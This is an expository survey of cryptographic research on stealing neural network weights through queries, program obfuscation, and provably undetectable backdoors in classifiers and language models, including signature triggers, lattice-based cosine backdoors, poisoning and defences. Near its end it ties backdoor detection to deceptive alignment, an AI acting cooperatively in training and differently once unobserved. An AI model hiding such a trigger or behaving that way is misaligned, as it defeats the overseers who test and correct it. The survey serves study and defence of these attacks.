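The explanation for why the defence should work has a gap. If two neurons are identical, the mixture of their weights has the same ratios as either one alone, so the attacker recovers one neuron in place of two and the copy is still exact. If they are only similar, they switch at slightly different points, and the attacker can tell them apart by taking smaller steps. Kurian and Aysu also calculate that the defence cuts the chance of a successful attack on one network from 0.74 to 0.0017. But this is the chance that a random input falls between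 the points where two neurons switch, and the attacker finds those points by binary search rather than by trying random inputs.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, explain why the original attack failed. In six protected networks, they measured in 1,571 directions around each kink. With steps of about 0.00003 or smaller, no measurement made two first-layer neurons switch at once. The attack failed later, when it sorted its measurements by neuron. With 784 inputs, it treated two measurements as the same neuron if just ten of their weight ratios agreed. In the four protected networks whose sorting errors the paper lists in detail, this grouped all the first-layer neurons together.

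The fix compares all the weights at once and also checks the biases. With this change, the attack recovered every first-layer neuron in all six networks, with relative errors of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. Before, it had recovered none. The tests cover only the first layer and don't include the neurons' signs, which may also be harder to determine when neurons are alike. Still, the defence had relied on confusing one sorting rule, and it lasted about a year.

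Returning less precise scores isn't a reliable defence either. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that works on rounded outputs by measuring slopes over longer distances.

### Copying the behaviour

A competitor rarely needs the exact weights, because she can train her own network on the model's answers to ordinary inputs, a process called *distillation*. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between extracting a model to perform well on the same task and extracting it to reproduce its answers, including its mistakes. Distillation is usually enough for the first purpose. It doesn't require special inputs, exact scores or knowledge of the architecture, and the copy can have a completely different design.

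A password keeps outsiders from getting good answers, but a paying customer has the password and can use the answers she receives to train a copy of the model that works without one.

A distilled copy may not match the original on inputs unlike those the attacker collected. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reported that small language models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style well enough to impress human raters, but improved little or not at all on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover well. A competitor with a strong model of her own and many more answers is in a better position. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for training.

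### How much of a commercial language model leaks

Exact extraction from commercial language models has reached only the last layer. This layer multiplies an internal vector h, of length d, by a matrix W to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary. The list of scores is therefore always a linear combination of the same d columns of W. The vocabulary may have 50,000 or more tokens, while d may be only a few thousand.

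An attacker who collects more than d complete lists of scores can learn d, the width of the model, because only d of the lists are linearly independent. The attacker can also recover W up to an invertible d-by-d matrix, which stays unknown because changing the coordinates of h and adjusting W to match leaves the scores the same.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, in 2024 for under $20, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI's interface returned only a few of the highest scores, but it let users raise the score of any token, so the researchers could raise each token's score in turn until the interface returned it. OpenAI and Google later changed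 their interfaces to make the attack harder.

The last layer is a small part of such a model and isn't enough to run a copy. To recover earlier layers with the methods used on ReLU networks, an attacker would need to choose the numbers that enter each layer, but she can choose only tokens through a text interface. She would also have to deal with the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens and which the networks in those experiments lack.

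Kurian and Aysu wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated cryptanalytic extraction on convolutional networks or language models. Within a year, researchers had demonstrated it on convolutional networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks a component of many language models, but in isolation from the rest of the model. Users of a commercial model can't query one component separately, so this is still far from extracting the whole model through its answers.

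### Why there is no proof that a model is hard to copy

Queries provably don't help an efficient attacker copy a pseudorandom function. Suppose the function returns a single bit, and some efficient program could query it and then predict its value on new inputs 60% of the time. On a truly random function, the program would be right only half the time, because the value at a new input is unrelated to the earlier answers. Anyone could therefore use the program to tell the two functions apart. No efficient test can tell a pseudorandom function from a random one, so no such program exists. The proof again assumes only that one-way functions exist.

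Some neural networks are at least as hard to copy as AES is to break. The protected AES network by Gerault and colleagues is a ReLU network, and in exact arithmetic, anyone who could reproduce its function from queries would have broken AES. So if AES is secure, no efficient extraction method works on every ReLU network. A claim that an attack runs in "polynomial time" can therefore apply only to networks that meet certain conditions.

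This gives the owner of an image classifier little assurance, because nobody has shown that training on ordinary data produces networks that are this hard to learn. Carlini and colleagues cite a result that networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as their depth grows. It applies to learners that see only statistical averages, whereas an extraction attacker chooses each input and sees the individual answer. They also point out that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen inputs, while the designers of neural networks aimed for accuracy.

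A model's usefulness makes it harder to prove that an attacker can't copy it through its answers. A classifier is valuable because its answers on new inputs follow patterns that were present in old ones, and the owner's training run showed that a program can learn those patterns from examples. An attacker with enough similar inputs can repeat the training, using the model's answers as labels. She may lack the inputs or the computing power, and copying the largest models can be prohibitively expensive. But the owner has to estimate that expense, and it can fall as methods improve. With a pseudorandom function, the owner can make copying infeasible by choosing a longer key.

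Adding a pseudorandom function or a signature check to a model doesn't make the part that customers pay for any harder to learn. Obfuscating the code also can't hide a function that people can learn by running it.

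## What does program obfuscation guarantee once the attacker has the code?

An attacker who holds a program can read it and run it as often as she likes. An ideal obfuscator would ensure that the code gives her nothing she couldn't have learned by sending queries to the original. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, the full version of a 2001 paper), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues call this ideal a *virtual black box* and prove that no obfuscator achieves it for all programs. Cryptographers have since worked mostly with a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

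### The virtual black box

An obfuscator O turns a program C into a new program O(C). It must preserve C's answer on every input and make the program at most polynomially larger. It is a virtual black box if, for every efficient attacker A who reads O(C), there is an efficient simulator S who only queries C and does equally well:

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[Sᶜ = 1]| is negligible.

Here Sᶜ means that the simulator S can query C but can't see its code. Both A and S output a single bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about C. Barak and colleagues chose this weak definition because ruling it out also rules out the stronger ones. If A could output anything, it could output O(C), which is a working program. S can't produce such a program when queries aren't enough to learn the function.

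### Running a program on its own code

The impossibility proof starts with two programs, C and D, that share two random k-bit secrets, α and β. C outputs β if its input is α and zeros otherwise. D takes another program's code as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only send queries sees almost nothing but zeros. To get anything else, she would have to guess α, or give D a program that happens to output β on α. Her chance of doing either is exponentially small, so she can't tell C from a program Z that always outputs zeros.

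An attacker who holds scrambled versions of both programs can run D on C and get 1. If she had Z instead of C, she would almost certainly get 0. She therefore learns one bit from the code that she can't learn from queries. Scrambling can't prevent this, because D's output depends only on how C behaves, which the obfuscator has to preserve.

Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program, with an added input bit that selects between them. The attacker splits the obfuscated program into its two halves and runs one on the other.

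Circuits need an extra step because a circuit has a fixed input length and may be too large to fit into its own input. The modified D outputs an encrypted α and can combine encrypted bits. The attacker uses this operation to evaluate C on the encrypted α, gate by gate, and D returns α if the result decrypts to β. This version needs one-way functions, but any efficient obfuscator of this kind would provide them, so the impossibility holds without any unproved assumption.

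Assuming one-way functions exist, Barak and colleagues construct programs whose complete original code anyone can rebuild from any equivalent program, even one produced by an obfuscator with unlimited time. They also construct signature schemes and pseudorandom functions that meet the usual security definitions but whose secret key anyone can compute from any program that runs them. So even if a keyed component is secure against queries, an attacker may be able to extract its key once the owner releases the code, however well it is obfuscated.

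Under assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, the impossibility result extends even to shallow circuits whose units compare a sum with a threshold, much like the units of a simple neural network. But the counterexamples are all contrived. They rule out an obfuscator that works for every program, and leave open whether one could protect a particular useful program.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

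Barak and colleagues also proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator O meets this definition if, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size that give the same answer on every input, no efficient test can tell O(C₁) from O(C₂) with more than a negligible advantage.

The definition of iO doesn't cover two programs that differ on even one input, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. For example, every equivalent version of the joined program from the impossibility proof reveals α and β, so the iO version does too.

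An obfuscator with unlimited time could satisfy the definition by listing all circuits of the same size as C in alphabetical order and outputting the first one that behaves like C. It would turn equivalent circuits of the same size into the same circuit, so nobody could tell which one it started from. But that circuit could be perfectly readable.

iO does hide a secret if some equivalent program doesn't contain it. Suppose a lock outputs 1 only on the password p, and stores p in its code. A second lock stores y = f(p), where f is a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output, and it outputs 1 if f(x) = y. The two locks behave identically, so after padding to the same size, their obfuscations are indistinguishable. If someone could extract p from the first obfuscated lock, she could also extract it from the second. But anyone who knows only y can build the second lock, so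 she would have inverted f.

Barak and colleagues prove a more general statement of this kind. Suppose another obfuscator O′ hides something about C, and the owner pads C with filler until it is as large as O′(C). The padded C and O′(C) behave identically, so O(padded C) is indistinguishable from O(O′(C)). Anyone who has O′(C) can compute O(O′(C)), so neither reveals more than O′(C) does. An efficient iO scheme is therefore as good as any other obfuscator if the owner pads the program enough, though that may still not be good enough for a given program. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) credits Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) with showing that iO and "best-possible" obfuscation are equivalent for efficient obfuscators.

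### Assumptions and cost

The first candidate obfuscation scheme for all circuits dates from 2013. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, one line of early constructions expanded a program of size s to about s^10.92, and later work reduced this to s⁵. Even at s⁵, a program of size 1,000 would grow to size 10¹⁵, before counting constant factors.

In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed iO from well-studied assumptions. Their 2022 version assumes that certain noisy linear equations are hard to solve, that a problem about bilinear maps is hard, and that very simple pseudorandom generators exist. Cryptographers build bilinear maps from elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Several candidate constructions are designed to resist quantum computers, but they depend on newer assumptions. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified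 Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) mentions one that relies on a new variant of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret vector from noisy linear equations.

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, make a similar trade. Their scheme relies on LWE, a stronger version called evasive LWE, and all-product LWE, which they introduced. Its proof also uses an idealised model of a hash function. In his *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (2025), Suegami cites two recent papers that attack forms of evasive LWE and suggests changes to the scheme that would block those attacks.

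The June 2026 revision of the Diamond iO paper still describes iO as "far from practical", although by its own estimate it makes one bottleneck, a conversion step, at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. That step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated time to run the obfuscated program. Even if the step took only a billionth of a second, the whole run would take more than 3 × 10¹⁶ years. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin also says in Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* that, with cautious parameters, expected running times exceed the lifetime of the universe.

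Working code exists only for tiny cases. Obfuscating a circuit with a 4-bit input can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so listing the 16 outputs would obfuscate it perfectly. The code was also incomplete when Suegami presented it in June 2025, because it encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit. Its parameters may also have been too optimistic for security.

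The Ethereum Foundation group PSE runs the Machina iO project. Its roadmap in *Machina iO* scheduled the first obfuscation of programs with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026. By comparison, a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 6,272 bits.

### Obfuscation preserves the answers

Even perfect obfuscation with no overhead would have a limit that follows from its definition. Let L be any procedure that queries a program C and uses the answers to produce something useful, such as a copy of a model or an adversarial example.

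1. The attacker has O(C) and runs L on her own computer.
2. Whenever L asks for C(x), she runs O(C) on x and passes on the result.
3. O(C) and C agree on every input, so L receives the answers it would have received from C and produces the same output.

An attacker can learn from the obfuscated program anything she could learn by querying the original, because obfuscation must preserve the program's answers. This follows from that requirement alone, so it holds for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), virtual black-box obfuscation and any future definition that keeps the requirement.

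Even the strongest guarantee, virtual black-box obfuscation, doesn't hide a model that an attacker can recover exactly from queries. For example, a linear model with 784 inputs computes w₁x₁ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b. Setting every input to 0 gives b, and setting one input at a time to 1 and subtracting b gives each weight, so 785 queries recover the whole model. An obfuscator could send those queries itself, publish the weights and b, and still satisfy the definition, because the published program reveals only what queries already reveal. Barak and colleagues point out that the same trick works for any class of functions that a program can learn exactly from queries.

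The extraction attacks on ReLU networks would also work on the obfuscated network if it returned equally precise scores. Distillation would work even if the scores were less precise.

Releasing an obfuscated model can make query attacks easier. A company that keeps its model on a server can charge for queries, limit them or look for suspicious patterns. It can't do any of this once the attacker runs the model herself. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that companies could save computing costs by giving users obfuscated models to run, but acknowledge that obfuscation doesn't stop privacy attacks that use only a model's answers. An attacker who just wants to use the model doesn't need to extract it, because the obfuscated file is already a working copy.

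### Hiding a trigger from someone who reads the code

The signature trigger is undetectable to someone who can only send queries, but anyone who opens the file can see the verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues noted that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) alone is too weak to hide it. iO's guarantee covers only programs that behave identically on every input, and a model with a trigger behaves differently from the honest model on some inputs. An obfuscated network also looks nothing like one that comes straight from training, so a bank expecting an ordinary network would notice at once.

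Kalavasis and colleagues get round the second problem by assuming that an honest supplier also obfuscates her models, to protect her intellectual property and training data. She trains a network, converts it into a circuit, applies iO and converts the result back into a network. The dishonest supplier does the same, but adds a trigger just before applying iO.

To solve the first problem, they use a *pseudorandom generator*, a function G that stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. The supplier picks a secret seed s, computes r = G(s) and stores only r in the circuit. Part of each input, made up of the least significant bits of its numbers, holds a candidate seed u and a candidate signature σ. The rest of the input is w. If h is the original model, the altered model is

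g(w, u, σ) = the supplier's chosen answer if G(u) = r and σ is a valid signature on w, and h(w, u, σ) otherwise.

If r is replaced with a truly random string of 2λ bits, no efficient attacker can detect the change, because that would mean distinguishing G's output from random. G has at most 2^λ outputs among 2^(2λ) possible strings, so the chance that any seed produces the new r is at most 2^(−λ). With overwhelming probability, then, no input u satisfies G(u) = r, and the trigger never fires. The altered circuit then behaves exactly like h on every input, so iO makes its obfuscation indistinguishable from an obfuscation of h padded to the same size.

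Together, the two steps imply that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from the honest obfuscated one, even with access to every weight.

The generator hides the trigger, and the signature makes it non-replicable. Without the signature, anyone who saw one triggered input could copy the seed into others. Kalavasis and colleagues remark that without obfuscation a reader would see the secret signing key, but the circuit they define contains only the public verification key. Obfuscation hides the existence of the check, but a reader couldn't sign new inputs even without it.

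The method also extends to language models, where the key holder hides the seed in the wording of a prompt, for example through a pattern of deliberate typing errors. This version has no signature, so anyone who decodes the seed from one triggered prompt can reuse it.

An honest owner could use the same proof to lock a model. The program h would refuse every request, and the correct seed would switch on the valuable model. A thief with the file but not the seed then can't tell whether it contains a model or only refusals. Ordinary encryption also protects the file against this thief and takes very little computation. But a customer who decrypts an ordinary encrypted file gets the original weights, whereas unlocking the obfuscated file only lets the customer get answers from a program that is still scrambled.

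A buyer of models can protect herself by refusing obfuscated ones. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and iO currently takes too much computation for any honest supplier to run it on a useful network. A bank could also overwrite the least significant bits of each application before running the model. This would destroy the seed and signature, and it would hardly change ordinary answers if the model isn't very sensitive to small changes.

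### Judging one suspicious input

Overwriting bits works only if the defender knows where the trigger sits. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask what a defender can do in general if she has the model's code and has to judge one particular input. They define a game with functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution 𝒟 of inputs and an honest function f from a known class.
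2. Chance draws a trigger x* from 𝒟.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from 𝒟.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to say which. She sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from 𝒟.

With unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that she can guarantee is

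max(½, 1 − Θ(VC·ε)).

VC is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, which measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. For rules of the form "answer 1 if x is at least t", it is 1, because these rules can label a single point either way but can't answer 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. Θ means "up to constant factors", and the ½ is what the defender gets by guessing.

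She tries to work out what a normal function would output on the suspicious input. She draws random inputs, labels them with the function she was given, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the suspicious input's label. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority label differs from the function's output, she reports a backdoor.

Each sample must be small enough that it probably misses the inputs on which f and f* differ, which means about 1/(5ε) examples. It must also be large enough for the learner to predict accurately, and the learner's error rate is about the VC dimension divided by the number of examples. A sample can meet both requirements when the VC dimension times ε is small. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the proof gives a failure probability of about 15 × 1,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.5 per cent.

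A smaller ε therefore helps the defender, even though the backdoor then triggers less often. The attacker has to find a function that differs from the original at x* and almost nowhere else, and a class with a low VC dimension has few such functions. But if the class can label 1,000 points in every possible way, the attacker can make 𝒟 uniform over those points and flip the label of one. Then ε is 1/1,000, every labelling is equally plausible, and the defender can only guess.

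### Why the trigger has to be random

The guarantee depends on the trigger x* being drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f. Suppose the class consists of functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker could see x* first, she could choose an f that returns 1 at x* and an f* that returns 1 at some other random point, in effect removing a backdoor from f instead of adding one. Whether or not there was a backdoor, the defender would then receive a function and an input that almost certainly isn't the point where that function returns 1. The defender could do no better than guess, even though the class has VC dimension 1.

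The learning strategy also depends on the trigger being chosen at random. A learner's error rate is an average over inputs from 𝒟, so it applies to the trigger only if the trigger is drawn from 𝒟 too. A loan application with a signature in its last bits isn't a random draw from ordinary applications, so Christiano and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover the signature trigger.

### Learning as a defence, and obfuscation against it

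The unlimited defender's learning algorithm takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defender can use the same strategy if the class is *efficiently learnable*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a nearly correct function from random labelled examples. She can then win with any desired probability below 1, as long as ε is small enough. Efficient learnability therefore lets a customer check a model's answers for a backdoor, but it also lets a competitor use those answers to copy the model.

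Efficient defence is impossible for general polynomial-size circuits if iO and one-way functions exist. Here the attacker's honest function f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with key K and a one-bit output. To build the backdoored version f*, she replaces K with a *punctured* key, which computes the function correctly everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about its value there. She then adds a line of code that outputs the wrong bit at x* and obfuscates the result.

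The proof that the defender fails uses a third program, which has the punctured key but gives the correct bit at x*. This program behaves exactly like f, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the stored bit, and the punctured key doesn't reveal which value of that bit is correct. The defender therefore can't distinguish f from f*, even though she has the complete code and the trigger input x*.

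In this construction ε is 2⁻ⁿ for inputs of n bits, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, but extracting the information from the code takes too long. The proof applies to a function that nobody can learn from examples, so it doesn't show that backdoors in ordinary image classifiers are equally hard to spot. But the learning strategy gives no guarantee for neural networks in general, because large enough networks can compute any such circuit.

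Some backdoor defences don't involve learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the input bits are uniformly random, a leaf 30 tests deep receives one input in 2³⁰, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one input in a million to leaves at least that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore has to involve a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can check how deep a suspicious input goes, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

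Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it looks at how the function reaches its answer. But looking for rarely used parts doesn't always work. They give a logical formula that differs from an honest one on only one of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, yet every gate in it receives each combination of input values at least an eighth of the time.

The motivation for this work is *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system would behave cooperatively during training and differently when it found no signs of being trained. Such a system would resemble f*, with the absence of those signs as its trigger. The comparison is imperfect because nobody draws this trigger at random. But the developers have the training data and the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. Such information can be decisive. In the construction with the punctured key, a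 defender who had the original key K could compute the correct bit and detect the trigger immediately.

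## Can a secret hidden in the weights withstand someone who reads them?

Indistinguishability obfuscation can hide a trigger from someone who reads the code, but only in models that an honest supplier would also have obfuscated. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction avoids this condition. It produces an ordinary-looking network with a standard training algorithm and puts the secret into the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. Its security depends on a version of the learning with errors (LWE) problem being hard to solve.

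### Noisy equations and sliced clouds

An LWE problem hides a list of whole numbers behind equations that are slightly wrong. With the secret (4, 7) and arithmetic modulo 17, one equation might be

3s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 12 (mod 17).

The exact value is 13, and whoever set the problem added an error of −1. If the equations were exact, anyone could solve them by adding and subtracting them until one unknown remained. But each step also combines the errors, which soon grow large enough to hide the answer. When the secret has hundreds of entries, nobody knows an efficient way to find it, or even to distinguish the equations from ones with random right-hand sides.

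A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding its shortest vectors seems to be hard even for quantum computers. Regev proved that an efficient method for solving random LWE problems would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of such lattice problems, as Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) recount in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*.

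Continuous LWE, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021, uses real numbers instead. The setter picks a secret direction s of length 1 and draws a point y from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. She publishes y together with

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1).

Here ⟨y, s⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, γ is at least 2√d, e is a small error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to tell z from a random fraction.

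If she keeps only the points whose z is close to ½ and then discards z, the remaining points look like a round Gaussian cloud from almost every direction, but along s they form thin parallel layers. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows s can see the layers at once. Without s, telling the cloud from an ordinary Gaussian one is as hard as solving the lattice problems.

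### Cosines that change sign together

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to *random Fourier features*, a training method from 2007. The network has one hidden layer of m cosines:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

The algorithm draws each gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and each bᵢ at random between 0 and 1. It then trains only the output weights wᵢ.

A dishonest supplier instead draws the gᵢ from the sliced cloud, so that for her secret key k, every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle in each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, each cosine becomes almost exactly its negative. The table shows this for the key (1, 2) and the input (1, 0), with every bᵢ set to 0.

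| gᵢ | ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ | Cosine at x | Cosine at x + k |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, −0.2) | 0.5 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| (−0.7, 0.1) | −0.5 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| (0.3, 0.6) | 1.5 | −0.31 | 0.31 |

Every cosine changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, whatever the output weights are. This flips the classifier's answer, although no part of the network checks for a trigger. In practice the products are only close to half-integers, which adds a small error to the flipped score, so the proof assumes that no valid input has a score too close to zero.

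The key can be zero in most coordinates, so that the trigger changes only a few inputs, perhaps 100 of 10,000. But the hidden problem then has only 100 dimensions, so a trigger that changes fewer inputs is also easier to find.

### What the guarantee covers

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester can tell the backdoored classifier from an honest one, even with every weight and all the training data. The proof assumes that finding approximately shortest vectors is infeasible for the hardest lattices. Suppose a tester could tell the classifiers apart. Someone with a set of points that are either Gaussian or sliced could use them as the gᵢ, train the output weights as usual, and give the resulting classifier to the tester. The tester's answer would reveal whether the points were Gaussian or sliced, which the lattice assumption implies is infeasible to determine.

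This backdoor works however the output weights are trained, even if the training method is designed to resist adversarial examples. The supplier tampers only with the random numbers, so she could still prove to the client that she ran the right algorithm on the right data. The client would have to provide the random numbers or generate them jointly with the supplier to rule out the backdoor. That is feasible if the client is only renting computing power, but harder if the client also relies on the supplier to choose the method.

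The theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for one layer of ReLU neurons, based on a different problem, sparse PCA. The secret there is a direction along which the weights vary slightly more than expected. Most modern networks have many layers, all of which are trained.

This trigger is also easy to replicate, unlike the signature trigger. Anyone who sees an input before and after the supplier doctored it can subtract the original from the doctored version to get k, then use k to flip the model's answer on other inputs.

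The key may not give its holder much power. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without it can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key does, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. An experiment by Collins and colleagues suggests why. Adding a random fake key to the inputs changed 49% of the answers. A shift as long as the key moves a typical cosine through several full cycles, so the angle it ends at is effectively random. An attacker who tries random shifts on one input should therefore need only about two attempts. The real key adds a single shift that works on nearly every input without testing.

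### Why passing tests is weak evidence

Collins and colleagues implemented the cosine backdoor in Python. Their main test used 64 inputs, 1,200 cosines and a key that changes ten coordinates. The backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one, and the real key changed 86.9% of its answers. In this test, the products ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ could differ from a half-integer by up to about 0.1. Reducing that tolerance to 0.001 raised the share of changed answers to at least 99.8%.

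They then ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs. None showed a significant difference between the backdoored and clean models. The main weight and output tests also showed none at other sizes, up to 128 inputs and a key touching 40 coordinates.

The experiment shows that the trigger works and that planting it takes no special software, but it doesn't show that the key is hard to find. The tests on the weights compare overall shape and spread, which the sliced cloud is designed to match. The digits of π also pass the usual tests of randomness, even though anyone can compute them. A test along the direction of k would expose the layers immediately, so security depends on how long it takes to find k, and none of the six tests involves searching for it.

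To check the tests, Collins and colleagues compared two clean models and again found no difference. This shows that the tests don't raise false alarms. To show that the tests can catch a defect, the researchers would have needed a model with a known defect.

They acknowledge that they chose the sizes for convenience and that the sizes may be too small to make the lattice problem hard. They expected keys that touch a larger share of the inputs to be easier to detect, but found no such trend. In the 2022 proof, the difficulty comes from the number of coordinates the key touches, so the smallest keys are more likely to be weak.

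Collins and colleagues didn't attempt the reduction from lattice problems, and they didn't test the backdoor against further training, noise added to the inputs, or a tester who adapts her queries to earlier answers. They also point out that client logs pose a risk to the key holder that the theorem doesn't cover, because the same shift k will turn up in every doctored input.

### A key that every honest network might contain

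The cosine backdoor is undetectable only to testers with limited computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds even against unlimited computation, for networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with n columns and far fewer rows, m. Its entries are Gaussian, and training never changes them.
2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. This excludes the ordinary ReLU but allows the "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01.
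3. The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a limited range, such as the colour values of an image.

The key z is a list of n entries, each 1 or −1. The supplier picks z first and then draws each row a of the matrix A so that ⟨a, z⟩ is almost zero. Then A(x + z) is almost equal to Ax, so the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient attacker who has all the weights but not z can find two different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close.

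The backdoor is hard to detect because honestly generated matrices contain such keys too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists z. For a small number κ and a random row a, ⟨a, z⟩ is within κ times its usual size with probability about κ, so roughly 2ⁿκᵐ lists meet this bound for all m rows. This number stays above 1 as long as κ is larger than 2^(−n/m). Above that limit, the supplier plants a kind of key that nearly every honest matrix already has, although nobody could find it there. The only trace of the planting is that her method slightly favours matrices with more such keys.

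No test, however slow, can flag backdoored models at a rate more than about √(m/n) above its rate for honest ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. The key holder can bring two outputs closer together than any efficient outsider can, and this advantage is of order 2^(n/m).

If the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers, then n/m = 100. Since √(1/100) = 0.1, a tester might flag a backdoored model up to about ten percentage points more often than one without a backdoor. Cryptographers would normally consider this gap far too large, and reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would require a compression ratio of a million.

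One efficient test sums the squares of the first-layer weights. Making each row almost perpendicular to z lowers the expected total from 1,000,000 to about 999,900. The total varies by about 1,400 between honest matrices, so the test gains only about three percentage points on a single model. Over 800 models from the same supplier, though, the average shortfall would be about two standard errors.

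The key holder's advantage is far larger, since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. The full formula divides this by √(nm), which leaves 10²⁷, and by the distortion in the later layers. Each leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 can reduce the guaranteed advantage by another factor of 100, so ten of them could bring it down to about 10⁷. The theorem also assumes as much numerical precision as the construction needs. In 64-bit arithmetic, rounding errors prevent a sum of 10,000 terms from reliably getting closer to zero than about 10⁻¹⁴, so an ordinary computer couldn't achieve an advantage of 10²⁷.

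Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor on small pictures of clothing, using a network whose first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The theorem guarantees no advantage at that compression ratio of about 3. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted key brought the output to within about 10⁻¹⁰ of zero, while the best of three simple search methods got no closer than 0.03. The statistical proof does not cover keys this strong. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient test would detect them, but leave the question open.

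This backdoor maps distant inputs to close outputs, the reverse of what an ordinary adversarial example does. A key holder could add a large multiple of z to an image, changing it visibly, and a recognition system would still match it to the original. She can't use the backdoor to get a rejected loan application approved with an invisible edit.

An honest developer could use the key to prove that she trained a model. She reveals z, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives almost the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. This works only once, because afterwards everyone knows z. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince others that she knows z without revealing it.

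Other work from 2026, including *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, hides backdoors in larger and pre-trained image classifiers too, but its guarantees are weaker or partly empirical.

### Secrets that enter through the labels

In all these constructions, the supplier controls the random numbers or the weights. But many attackers can only *poison* the training data by adding examples whose labels teach the model a hidden rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a rule installed only through labels can't be cryptographically hard to reconstruct.

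If an attacker can install the rule by training on labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. The attacker therefore can't use training to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. This is why the attacker can't rely on training to produce a password check as strong as a cipher.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together, but neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance when the rule came from a relative of LWE.

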